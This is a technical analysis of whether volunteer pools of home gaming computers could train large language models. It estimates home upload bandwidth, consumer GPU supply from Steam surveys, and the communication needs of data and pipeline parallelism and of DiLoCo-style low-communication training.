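Adding up the speeds providers advertise would overstate a pool's bandwidth, partly because few homes get the full speed of their line. *Further findings from our latest look at the nation’s connectivity* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, puts the average maximum download speed of British lines at 370 Mbps, 30% more than a year before. That implies an average of about 285 Mbps a year earlier, when Ookla's median download speed for Britain was 147 Mbps. Part of the gap arises because a minority of very fast lines pulls up the average but has little effect on the median. Slow Wi-Fi accounts for some of the rest.

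The second reason is that neighbours share capacity. One common kind of home fibre carries about 1.25 Gbps of uploads for a group of 32 homes. If all 32 uploaded at the world median of 57 Mbps, they would need 1.8 Gbps, so only about 22 could run at that speed together, or all 32 at 39 Mbps. Further into the network, many such groups share links with even less capacity per home, because providers buy enough for a busy evening, not for everybody uploading at once.

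Home connections are almost idle in the upload direction. The analytics company OpenVault found that a typical subscriber uploaded 59.4 gigabytes, up from 48 a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber*. Even if the subscriber sent all of it within one month, the average rate would be 0.18 Mbps, about 0.3% of the median line's speed. But providers rely on this low use when they decide how much equipment to install, and a large pool concentrated in a few towns would soon use up the spare capacity.

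### Caps, routers and dropouts

Some plans cap a household's monthly data use. A peer uploading continuously at 60 Mbps sends about 19 terabytes a month, so it would use up a one-terabyte allowance in 37 hours, or sooner if downloads also count. Even without a cap, a saturated upload link delays everything else the household sends, and video calls degrade first. To avoid this, a program would have to leave some of the bandwidth free.

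Peers can also have trouble reaching each other at all. A home router normally has one public internet address, which all the devices in the house share. When a computer contacts a website, the router records which device opened the connection and passes the reply back to it, a process called address translation. The router discards incoming messages that don't match a recorded connection, so two home computers that try to contact each other both fail.

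The usual remedy needs a third computer with a public address. Both peers contact it, and it sends each one the other's address and port number. The peers then send to each other at nearly the same moment, so that each router has already recorded an outgoing connection when the other peer's message arrives. This often works, but not with every router, and it is less reliable where a provider makes many customers share one public address. Peers that can't connect this way need a relay, a server that receives all their data and forwards it. If one in ten of a million homes needed a relay and uploaded at 60 Mbps, the relays would have to carry 6 Tbps, and the pool's operator would have to pay for that.

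Home connections also fail, and people turn off their computers. Suppose each peer is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 peers are all reachable at a given moment is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Training software would almost never get a response from every peer at a given step, so it has to continue without the missing ones.

### The total upload capacity

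Epoch AI takes about 60 Mbps as a typical home upload speed. A million homes at that speed could send 60 Tbps together, about as much as the external ports of two GB200 racks (144 chips) can carry. The external ports of a single Vera Rubin rack can carry about twice as much as the million homes could send.

The same calculation for the whole world gives 1.591 billion lines at 57 Mbps, or about 91 Pbps. Using SpeedOf.Me's 19.9 Mbps instead gives 32 Pbps. One 100-megawatt datacentre full of Rubin chips has ports for 72 Pbps, and all the world's AI datacentres together have ports for perhaps a hundred times the 91 Pbps home total.

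Both totals are rough. The true sum of line speeds is higher, because multiplying by a median leaves out the extra that the fastest lines contribute. But homes share capacity, which lowers the total they can use at once. Speed tests understate this reduction because only a tiny fraction of customers test their lines at any moment. If every home were on the shared fibre described above, with 39 Mbps each, the total would be 62 Pbps before the traffic reached the provider's busier links. Excluding China, at the same median, reduces the 91 Pbps total to 51 Pbps.

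As with the datacentre ports, no single peer could use these totals, since each home still has only its own 57 Mbps or so.

### What people have at home

The best public evidence on home graphics cards comes from Steam, the largest computer game store, whose owner, Valve, surveys users' hardware every month. The survey is voluntary, doesn't cover computers without Steam, and reports percentages rather than numbers of machines.

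No single graphics card dominates the Steam survey. The most common in November 2026 was NVIDIA's RTX 5070, with a 3.91% share according to DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026). ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) lists it at 3.68%. DonanımHaber probably used the table for Windows computers and ITHome the table for all computers, since Windows computers make up 93.57% of the survey and 3.91% of them is 3.66% of the total. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam* gives the shares of several other cards.

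The speeds below come from NVIDIA's specifications. The last column divides each card's 8-bit rate by that of an H100, which can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Card | Share of Steam computers | Memory | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.91% | 12 GB | 247 trillion | 0.125 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.74% | 12 GB (some 8) | 102 trillion | 0.05 |
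| RTX 4060 Laptop | 3.61% | 8 GB | about 110 trillion | 0.055 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.44% | 8 GB | 121 trillion | 0.06 |
| RTX 3050 | 3.26% | mostly 6 or 8 GB | 73 trillion | 0.04 |
| RTX 5060 | 3.20% | 8 GB | 153 trillion | 0.08 |
| GTX 1650 | 2.41% | 4 GB | negligible | under 0.01 |
| RTX 5080 | 1.84% | 16 GB | 450 trillion | 0.23 |

Advertised speeds make the conversion easy to get wrong. In plain 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's RTX 5070 is one-eighth as fast as an H100, but its advertised speed of 988 trillion AI operations a second makes it look half as fast. The advertised figure assumes 4-bit arithmetic and a technique that skips zeros. Each assumption doubles the figure, so the card's plain 8-bit speed is a quarter of the one advertised.

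Together these eight cards are in about a quarter of Steam computers, and they average 0.07 H100-equivalents, weighted by their shares. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, and 150 million computers is a reasonable round figure for today, consistent with desktop card sales of something like 30 to 40 million a year. At an average of 0.07 each, those computers total 10.5 million H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI chips that companies had bought by the middle of 2026.

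In theory, other devices add a lot of compute. The special AI circuits in Apple's computer chips do between 11 and 38 trillion operations a second, depending on the generation. A hundred million Macs at 20 trillion each would equal 1 million H100s. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles, which would add 0.8 million if each can do 20 trillion. A billion recent phones at the same speed would add 10 million, as much as all the gaming computers.

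Very little of this could join a pool. Console makers decide what software their machines run, so owners can't add a console to a pool without the maker's permission. Sony did once let the PlayStation 3 run Folding@home, a volunteer science project. Phones get hot, run on batteries and have little memory to spare. Their median upload speed on mobile networks is 13 Mbps, according to Ookla. The average mobile subscription in a rich country uses 20 gigabytes a month, according to the ITU, and a phone uploading at that speed would send that much in under three and a half hours. Home Wi-Fi removes that limit at night, but not the others. Macs are the most promising of the three because their graphics processor shares memory with the rest of the chip. An expensive Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory or more can hold an AI model too big for any gaming card, though it runs the model slowly.

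### From cards owned to cards available

Enthusiasts for home pools often argue, correctly, that gamers own more total computing power than any AI company. Gaming computers have about six times the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But several obstacles can keep owners from contributing their graphics cards to a pool.

The first constraint is memory. Training a model with a billion parameters at the traditional four bytes a number takes 16 gigabytes, because the card has to store the parameters, the gradient and two running averages used in the update formula. Shorter numbers and pipeline parallelism both reduce this, so 12 gigabytes is a lenient minimum. In the November survey, 40% of computers reported 12, 16 or 24 gigabytes. HotHardware suspected in the summer that much of the 16-gigabyte group was integrated graphics, which use the computer's ordinary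 memory and are slow, so this estimate counts only 30%. The remaining cards are faster than average, at about 0.12 H100-equivalents each, so this step removes 70% of the computers but only about half of the computing power.

The card must also be recent. NVIDIA's gaming cards gained 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which low-precision training uses, with the RTX 40 series. The older RTX 3060 has enough memory, but its 8-bit arithmetic works only on whole numbers, which suits running a model better than training one. Excluding cards of that age removes about a fifth of the remaining computing power.

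A computer also has to be switched on while its owner isn't playing games. No survey measures this well, so six hours a day, or 25% of the time, is a guess. Owners might leave their computers on for longer if they were paid more than their electricity bill.

Finally, the owner has to agree. Some evidence on this comes from Salad, a Utah company that rents out people's graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reported in September 2026 that Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer cards active each day. That is 0.04% of 150 million computers, so an assumption of 1% is generous, though a better offer could attract more people than Salad has.

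| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left | Plausible range for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Steam computers | 150 million at 0.07 each | 10.5 million | 130 to 250 million computers |
| At least 12 GB of graphics memory | 30% of computers, at 0.12 each | 5.4 million | 20% to 40%, at 0.10 to 0.15 each |
| 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | 80% of remaining power | 4.3 million | 70% to 90% |
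| Switched on and free | 25% of hours | 1.1 million | 10% to 60% |
| Owner willing | 1% | 11,000 | 0.1% to 5% |

The home fleet falls behind the leading laboratories at the fourth step of the calculation. Even if every owner of a suitable card took part, the pool would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025, and both have very likely grown since. The pool would reach 4.3 million, more than any one company has, only if every owner also left their machine on all day. If 1% of owners took part, it would have well under a hundredth of OpenAI's compute. Salad's 60,000 cards would amount to about 7,000 H100-equivalents if they were all as good as the cards in this calculation and were never turned off.

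Combining the most favourable end of every range gives about 400,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of one very large site in 2025. The least favourable ends give fewer than 200. Most of the difference comes from two human factors, willingness (which varies by a factor of 50) and free hours (a factor of six). Each hardware assumption varies by a factor of two at most, so better counts of graphics cards would hardly narrow the estimate.

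A home pool would still be weaker than a datacentre with the same total compute, because its chips are poorly connected. An RTX 5070 has an eighth of the compute of an H100, so a median home line of 57 Mbps gives it about 0.46 Gbps per H100-equivalent. A chip in a GB200 rack has about 160 Gbps per H100-equivalent for traffic leaving the rack, around 350 times as much, and it is also connected to the other chips in the rack.

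### How far to trust the survey

Steam's percentages move in ways that purchases can't explain. *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* (Khan, 2026) reported that the card's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% in a month in February 2026. By November it was back under 4%. Also in February, cards with 8 and 12 gigabytes of memory gained 16 percentage points between them, while the 16-gigabyte group lost more than nine. A change in who answered the survey, or in how Steam reads a computer's memory, is a much more likely cause than the spread of new mainstream cards, which was ITHome's explanation. A gain of 16% of 150 million computers would be 24 million, which is most of a year's sales of desktop cards.

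This matters most for the biggest cards. The 24-gigabyte group had a 2.32% share in November, or about 3.5 million computers, after losing 3.08 percentage points in a month. Anyone planning a pool of these cards in October would have expected more than twice as many. That error is still small compared with the uncertainty about owners' willingness to take part.

### The memory shortage

New home computers aren't likely to improve these numbers soon. AI datacentres have taken so much of the world's memory chip supply that prices have risen for other buyers. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that prices rose most steeply for graphics cards with more than 8 gigabytes, the ones a pool needs most. NVIDIA has brought back the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, a 2021 design, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Sales of that card add to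 the number of machines with enough memory, but it is less than half as fast as an RTX 5070 and doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will end. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) cites the financial company BNK, which expects memory prices to fall sharply in the middle of 2027. Earlier forecasts had the shortage lasting until at least 2028, and the memory maker SK hynix has mentioned 2030. Meanwhile, the stock of datacentre chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If that growth continued for a year from mid-2026 and the home stock did not change, gaming computers would fall from a third of the datacentre total to about an eighth.

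## How much data a training run must move

A pool can train a model only if its links move data as fast as its chips produce it. The amount of data can be roughly estimated from the size of the model, the number of bits in each value the peers send, and the way they divide the work.

### Exchanging gradients

In data parallelism, every peer needs the average of all the peers' gradients at each update. The peers usually compute it with an all-reduce, in which they form a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are peers. Each piece travels round the ring while the peers add their own values to it, and the totals then travel round again so that every peer has them all. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, showed that with *M* peers, each has to receive 2(*M* − 1)/*M* numbers for every parameter. That is one number with two peers,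 1.98 with a hundred, and almost two in any larger pool.

One exchange therefore takes this many seconds:

exchange time = 2 × *N* × *q* / *W*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *q* the number of bits in each number sent, and *W* the bandwidth of the link in bits per second. The number of peers no longer appears in the formula, so a new peer adds nothing to the traffic of the others. But *W* has to be the bandwidth of the slowest link in the ring. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that the slowest link dominates such an exchange and that one broken link can abort it. A single household uploading at 18 Mbps would hold back a thousand others that could upload at 300 Mbps.

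Epoch AI applied this formula to DeepSeek-V3 and a home upload speed of 60 Mbps. Each update would require sending 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits, or 43 trillion bits, which would take 8.3 days. The run had about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. A 10 Gbps business connection would shorten that to 32 years.

The formula also gives the largest model that a home line could handle if each exchange took ten minutes. A 60 Mbps line carries 36 billion bits in that time. At 64 bits per parameter (32 bits, sent twice), that is enough for 563 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. This is less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, and 235,000 ten-minute exchanges would still take four and a half years.

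### Communication against computation

A slow exchange does little harm if the peers compute for much longer between exchanges. Utilisation measured by time is computing time divided by computing plus communication time. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a large model trained over the internet, cites a test of an 8-billion-parameter model in which peers computed for about 4.5 minutes and then communicated for 12 seconds, for a utilisation of 95.7%. In the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, peers computed for 38 minutes and synchronised for 7, for a utilisation of 84%. Neither figure measures how hard the chips worked while they were computing.

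Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two go into the forward pass and four into the backward pass. If the whole pool does *S* useful FLOP per second, a batch of *B* tokens takes 6 × *N* × *B* / *S* seconds. Suppose that the peers take *H* steps between exchanges and that the exchange may last at most a fraction *f* of the computing time. Then the condition is:

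2 × *N* × *q* / *W* ≤ *f* × *H* × 6 × *N* × *B* / *S*

The number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the bandwidth that every peer needs:

*W* ≥ *q* × *S* / (3 × *f* × *H* × *B*)

For a mixture-of-experts model, the right-hand side is multiplied by the ratio of total parameters to the parameters each token uses, because the peers exchange every parameter but compute with only a small share of them for each token. This ratio is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

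The *S* in this formula is the speed of the whole pool. If an operator replaced 100 servers with 10,000 gaming computers of the same total speed, each gaming computer would need a link as fast as each server's. Data parallelism therefore favours a few powerful peers over many weak ones, even if every peer has enough memory to hold the whole model.

For example, a pool might do 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, the output of about 1,700 H100-equivalents working at 30% of their peak. It might use the same batch size as DeepSeek-V3, 63 million tokens, and send 32-bit numbers at every step. If communication may add 5% to the computing time, the margin Epoch AI used in its study of linked datacentres, each peer needs 3.4 Tbps, about 60,000 times the world's median home upload speed.

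### Reducing the traffic

Each term in the formula suggests a way to reduce the bandwidth needed. The most powerful is to increase *H*, the number of inner steps, or training steps a peer takes alone before it synchronises. DiLoCo does this, with up to 500 inner steps in its first tests. Compression lowers *q* by sending fewer or shorter numbers. Overlapping lets peers keep computing while data travels, so an exchange may last as long as the computing and *f* rises from 0.05 to 1. Applying these changes one after another to the example pool gives the following requirements.

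| Training method | Bandwidth per peer, all parameters used | Bandwidth per peer, DeepSeek-V3's design |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32 bits, 5% margin | 3.4 Tbps | 61 Tbps |
| With 500 inner steps | 6.8 Gbps | 123 Gbps |
| And 4-bit numbers | 850 Mbps | 15 Gbps |
| And full overlap | 42 Mbps | 770 Mbps |

A median home line could carry the 42 Mbps if it uploaded continuously and the computer connected to it could hold the model. Almost no home line could carry the 770 Mbps.

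Sending only some of the numbers reduces traffic by less than the fraction left out, because receivers also need to know which numbers were sent. If peers send a quarter of their 4-bit numbers, the values average one bit per parameter. A simple list marking each parameter as sent or unsent adds another bit, so traffic falls by half instead of three-quarters.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), a peer sends one fragment of the model and keeps training, then a few steps later merges the averaged fragment it receives with its own newer version. Each exchange only has to finish before those steps do. Spreading the fragments over time lowers the peak traffic but leaves the total unchanged. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, calculates the spare time by taking the length of those steps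 and subtracting the time spent waiting for enough groups of chips to report and the time spent exchanging data. With two steps of five seconds each, a three-second wait and a four-second exchange, three seconds are left, part of which the system can use to wait for slower groups.

Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth different methods need to keep chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gbps for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Their combined method needed 1 to 5 Gbps at every size, because larger models take longer over each step, which leaves more time to exchange data while the chips compute. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) reports a related simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, which needed 471.5 Gbps with data parallelism, 1.4 Gbps with a one-step overlap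 and 0.4 Gbps when the overlap lasted for the whole interval between exchanges. Even 0.4 Gbps is seven times the median home upload speed. Douillard and colleagues caution that their simulation covers only the links between sites.

Overlapping the exchange with computing also leaves less room for a larger model than simple division suggests. INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes and exchanged data for 7, but the same links could not support a model five times larger without slowing training. Epoch AI explains that, by the usual rules of thumb, a model *n* times larger needs about *n*² times the FLOP, so the developer uses a pool *n*² times faster to finish in the same time. Each step has *n* times more parameters and a batch about *n*^0.3 times larger, so the computing time shrinks to *n*^1.3 / *n*² of its previous length, while the exchange takes *n* times as long. The two times are equal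 when *n* is about 2.7, and for larger models the exchange takes longer than the computing.

### Critical batch size

Larger batches let the peers update less often, but only up to a point. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. At first, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed, but beyond the critical batch size the estimate is already good, and extra text does little to reduce the number further.

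*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) reviews a 2018 formula by McCandlish and colleagues that relates the number of updates in a training run to the number of tokens it processes. In this formula, a model needs at least *K* updates to reach a given quality, however large the batch, and at least *D* tokens, however small the batch. The critical batch size is *D*/*K*. With a tenth of that batch, training takes 11*K* updates and 1.1*D* tokens. At the critical size it takes 2*K* updates and 2*D* tokens, and at ten times the critical size it takes 1.1*K* updates and 11*D* tokens. More tokens require more computing power and more updates require more communication, so a pool with slow links can sensibly use larger batches than a datacentre would, but the extra computation soon becomes very large.

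Schaipp points out that this formula wrongly implies that the smallest possible batch is the most token-efficient. In experiments with the common training methods, the best batch size grows with the amount of training text and hardly changes with the size of the model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text with a batch of 63 million tokens. For that amount of text, Schaipp's own law, fitted to a large collection of small training runs, gives a best batch size of about 19 million tokens. Another research group's fit to the same runs gives nearly the same number, but an earlier law from DeepSeek gives 99 million.

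Schaipp also found that batch sizes across a roughly fourfold range waste no more than 5% of the compute. The best size is about twice the smallest in that range, so a pool could use a batch twice the best size and halve its number of exchanges while wasting about 5% of the compute.

The critical batch size also rises during training, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) confirmed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's intuitive explanation is that once a model predicts well, only a large sample of text reveals its remaining errors. Developers therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them, so a pool has to exchange data most often at the start.

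For very large runs, the estimated batch size depends heavily on which law is extrapolated. For a model trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI estimated a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which means 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds in a 100-day run. Schaipp's law gives a batch of about 300 million tokens and an update every 1.3 seconds, while DeepSeek's gives 2.9 billion and an update every 12.5 seconds. The best batch and the critical batch are slightly different quantities, but that does not explain a tenfold spread. Nobody has published a law tested anywhere near this scale.

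### Passing activations between layers

Pipeline parallelism moves different data, so it needs a different formula. For every token, a peer in the middle of the chain sends *d* activations forward and *d* gradients back. Here *d* is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, *d* is 12,288.

A standard layer has about 12 × *d*² parameters, so it needs about 72 × *d*² FLOP per token. Doubling the width doubles the data a peer sends for each token and quadruples the arithmetic. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, called this the square-cube law, because multiplying two square tables of numbers takes work proportional to the cube of their side while sending the result takes time proportional to the square. A peer that holds *k* layers and does *s* useful FLOP per second needs an upload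 speed of:

*W* = *q* × *s* / (36 × *k* × *d*)

The lowercase *s* is the peer's own speed, so a slow peer needs only a slow connection, however large the rest of the pool. This is the main advantage of pipeline parallelism for home computers. The next table applies the formula to one layer, 16-bit numbers and a modest graphics card that does 10 trillion useful FLOP per second.

| Model width | Parameters in one layer | FLOP per token | Tokens per second | Upload speed needed |
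|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13 million | 75 million | 132,000 | 4.3 Gbps |
| 4,096 | 201 million | 1.2 billion | 8,300 | 1.1 Gbps |
| 12,288 | 1.8 billion | 10.9 billion | 920 | 360 Mbps |

Ryabinin and colleagues measured how layer width affects chip use on servers joined by 500 Mbps links, each with one V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017. The chips were busy 32% of the time with a layer 4,096 wide on each server, and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's.

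A faster card needs a proportionally faster link. An RTX 5070 working at 30% of its 8-bit peak does about 74 trillion FLOP per second, so even at GPT-3's width it would need 2.7 Gbps without compression. The wide layers that make the best use of a slow link are also the hardest to fit in a home card's memory. Training one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B conventionally takes around 16 gigabytes, which is more than most gaming cards have. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argued that memory is manageable because a layer takes about 2 gigabytes, but that figure counts only the parameters, at two bytes each.

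When several peers in a pipeline hold the same layers, they must still average their gradients, as in data parallelism, but only for those layers. In a test by Ryabinin and colleagues with 16 peers and GPT-3-sized layers, processing a large batch took 168 minutes and averaging the gradients took 7.

Tensor parallelism benefits from the square-cube law too. But Ryabinin and colleagues calculated that it would become practical at 500 Mbps only for layers more than 65,000 numbers wide, over five times the width of GPT-3's layers.

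### When latency sets the pace

Peers in a pipeline also sit idle at the start and end of each step. The last peer has nothing to do until the first portion of the batch has passed through all the others, and the first peer has a similar wait at the end. If *P* peers process a batch in *m* portions, they are idle for (*P* − 1)/(*P* − 1 + *m*) of the time. Four peers are idle 43% of the time with four portions and 10% with 27. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that eliminates this idle time by doing some of the arithmetic during the wait, but it needs more memory.

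Smaller portions mean more messages, and each message is delayed by the network's latency. Ryabinin and colleagues kept the bandwidth at 500 Mbps and added delay. At GPT-3's width, the chips were busy 82% of the time with no added delay, 60% with a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 49% with 200. For the smallest model, the share fell from 18% to 3% at 100 milliseconds. More bandwidth could not have reversed these losses.

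Software can hide part of the delay by processing several portions of text at once, so that a peer always has one waiting. Adding about 100 milliseconds of delay increased the time to process a batch of text by a third in a conventional pipeline, and by 11% in the system that Ryabinin and colleagues built, in which every peer keeps a queue of incoming work.

Data parallelism tolerates latency better, but latency becomes a problem again in a long ring. With 1,000 homes in a ring and 20 milliseconds between neighbours, two trips round the ring take 40 seconds even if the messages are empty. This delay grows with the number of peers, which had dropped out of the bandwidth formula. Arranging the peers as a tree reduces the number of hops.

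Tensor parallelism suffers most, since its chips communicate after nearly every matrix multiplication. Epoch AI used this to derive a limit on model size that no number of extra chips can move. A model with *N* parameters needs about 20 × *N* tokens of text by the common rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, so it takes 20 × *N* / *B* updates. Each update has to pass through *L* layers forwards and backwards, with two multiplications per layer, which makes 4 × *L* delays of length *t* one after another. If training may last *T* seconds, the largest possible model is:

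*N* = *T* × *B* / (80 × *L* × *t*)

For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, latency limits the model to about 400 trillion parameters and the training to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. With the 20-millisecond delay of an internet hop, the limits fall to 180 billion parameters and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if every home had infinite bandwidth and every chip infinite speed. DeepSeek-V3's training used close to that much compute. Pools therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a single peer.

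### The estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run could get before moving data, both within and between chips, seriously reduced efficiency. They considered ordinary datacentre clusters of servers with eight H100 chips each and no internet links. For a three-month run, they put the limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that size, each chip would do less than 80% of the useful arithmetic per second that a single chip can sustain.

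At 30% of peak FLOP, a run that large would occupy about 4.3 million H100-equivalents for the three months, more than any single AI company had at the end of 2025. Dividing the work among that many chips is difficult. A larger model needs a larger cluster, but its batch size and number of layers grow slowly, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Smaller pieces require more data movement per unit of arithmetic, and past some point the chips wait for data.

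For this estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers as typical, and assumed that both would grow at about the same rate as models got larger. They also assumed Chinchilla scaling and chips that never fail, and used a simplified model of a neural network. In their formula, the limit in FLOP grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch ten times larger raises it a hundredfold. It also grows with roughly the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers. They warn that the result could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

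Newer hardware has a higher limit. The same formula gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a GB200 rack in place of the eight-chip server, taking half of the rack's 8-bit speed as its 16-bit speed. The GB300 rack has twice the external bandwidth, which would raise the limit sixteenfold, to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if everything else stayed the same. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that network and chip delays alone begin to reduce efficiency at about that point, so latency would then be the binding constraint. When they wrote, the limit had fallen between chip generations. The older A100 had a limit of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, higher than the H100's, because NVIDIA had increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its links.

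The assumed batch size of four million tokens, which GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used, is even more outdated than the assumed hardware. DeepSeek-V3 used almost 16 times as many tokens per batch. The limit grows with the square of the batch size, so this change alone would raise it about 250-fold. Epoch AI reported that a more generous law for the critical batch size, published days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, moved the limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With the law from DeepSeek, it rose to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic.

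Epoch AI later judged a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days feasible at 30% of peak, even with the chips spread across 23 sites. Most of the disagreement with the older estimate comes from that design's batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which is 275 times as large as the one Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. The 2 × 10²⁸ figure is therefore best read as the limit for 2024 hardware with 2020 batch sizes, and later evidence suggests that datacentre runs can go well past it.

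Chip failures, however, can make it more efficient to split a very large run into loosely connected parts, even inside one company's own buildings. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* presents a simulation of 2.4 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average, so a failure occurs about every 13 seconds. If the whole cluster trained as one unit, it would spend only 40% of its time on useful steps even if it could carry on without the broken parts, and 18% if it could not. Divided into 16 groups that do not wait for one another, it would reach 86%.

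### Floors, ceilings and the quality of the model

The exchange formula gives the minimum time needed to send a given number of bits over a given link. Real systems take longer because links are never full all the time. Some of these minimum times are so long that errors in the inputs hardly matter. Even if the home upload speed in the 5,000-year example were wrong by a factor of ten, ordinary data parallelism over home lines would still be hopeless. Software also cannot exceed the latency limit as long as developers train with the same batch sizes and numbers of layers.

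The low figures are less reliable. The 42 Mbps figure for the example pool means that the links can keep up with the chips when peers train alone for 500 steps, send 4-bit numbers and merge outdated updates. Each of these shortcuts changes the training itself, and the formula does not account for the quality of the resulting model.

Theory is only a little help in predicting how much a shortcut harms training. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues derived a bound on how far the peers' copies of a model drift apart, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of inner steps. When they trained real models with several ways of synchronising, the measured drift followed the order their theory predicted, but the quality of the training did not follow the drift. Measuring the harm from a shortcut therefore requires training the same model with and without it and comparing the two.

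## Experiments that cut communication

Researchers usually judge the harm from a communication shortcut by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in text outside its training data. Some report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

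### DiLoCo

Most shortcuts for data parallelism build on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. One round, from one exchange to the next, goes like this:

1. All peers start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each peer takes *H* inner steps on its own text, using an ordinary training formula, and ends with its own version of the parameters.
3. Each peer subtracts its version from θ. The difference, Δ, contains everything that changed during the round.
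4. The peers average their differences with one all-reduce.
5. Every peer applies the same outer step to θ, and the next round starts from the result.

The outer step uses momentum, which adds part of the earlier rounds' changes to the latest one, so that movement in a consistent direction builds up. With *v* as the running total and η as the size of the outer step:

*v* = 0.9 × previous *v* + average Δ

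new θ = θ − η × (average Δ + 0.9 × *v*)

Suppose a parameter starts the first round at 1.00 and two peers move it to 1.06 and 1.02. The differences are −0.06 and −0.02, which average −0.04. With η at 0.7, the new value is about 1.053, slightly above the plain average of 1.04. Momentum matters a good deal. Removing it from a DiLoCo run raised the final loss from 2.76 to 2.87 in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025).

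Exchanging updates once every *H* steps cuts traffic by a factor of *H*, and in 2023 this seemed to barely affect performance. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that eight peers did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

In later tests, models trained with less communication performed worse. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight peers on 10 billion tokens. Ordinary data parallelism reached a perplexity of 17.5, while DiLoCo reached 18.7 with 100 inner steps, 22.7 with 500 and 28.2 with 1,000. The short run probably explains some of the gap, since 10 billion tokens allowed only about 38 rounds of 500 steps. When the researchers tripled the training text, the gap at 100 inner steps shrank from 6.4% to 4.5%.

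### The cost of adding peers

The quality of a DiLoCo run also depends on how many peers share the work. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight peers. They used 30 inner steps, gave each model the same amount of text regardless of the number of peers, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. The table gives the final losses for the five largest sizes.

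| Parameters | Data parallelism | 2 peers | 4 peers | 8 peers | Compute needed with 8 peers, relative to data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.55 times |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 | 1.53 times |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.41 times |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.34 times |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.26 times |

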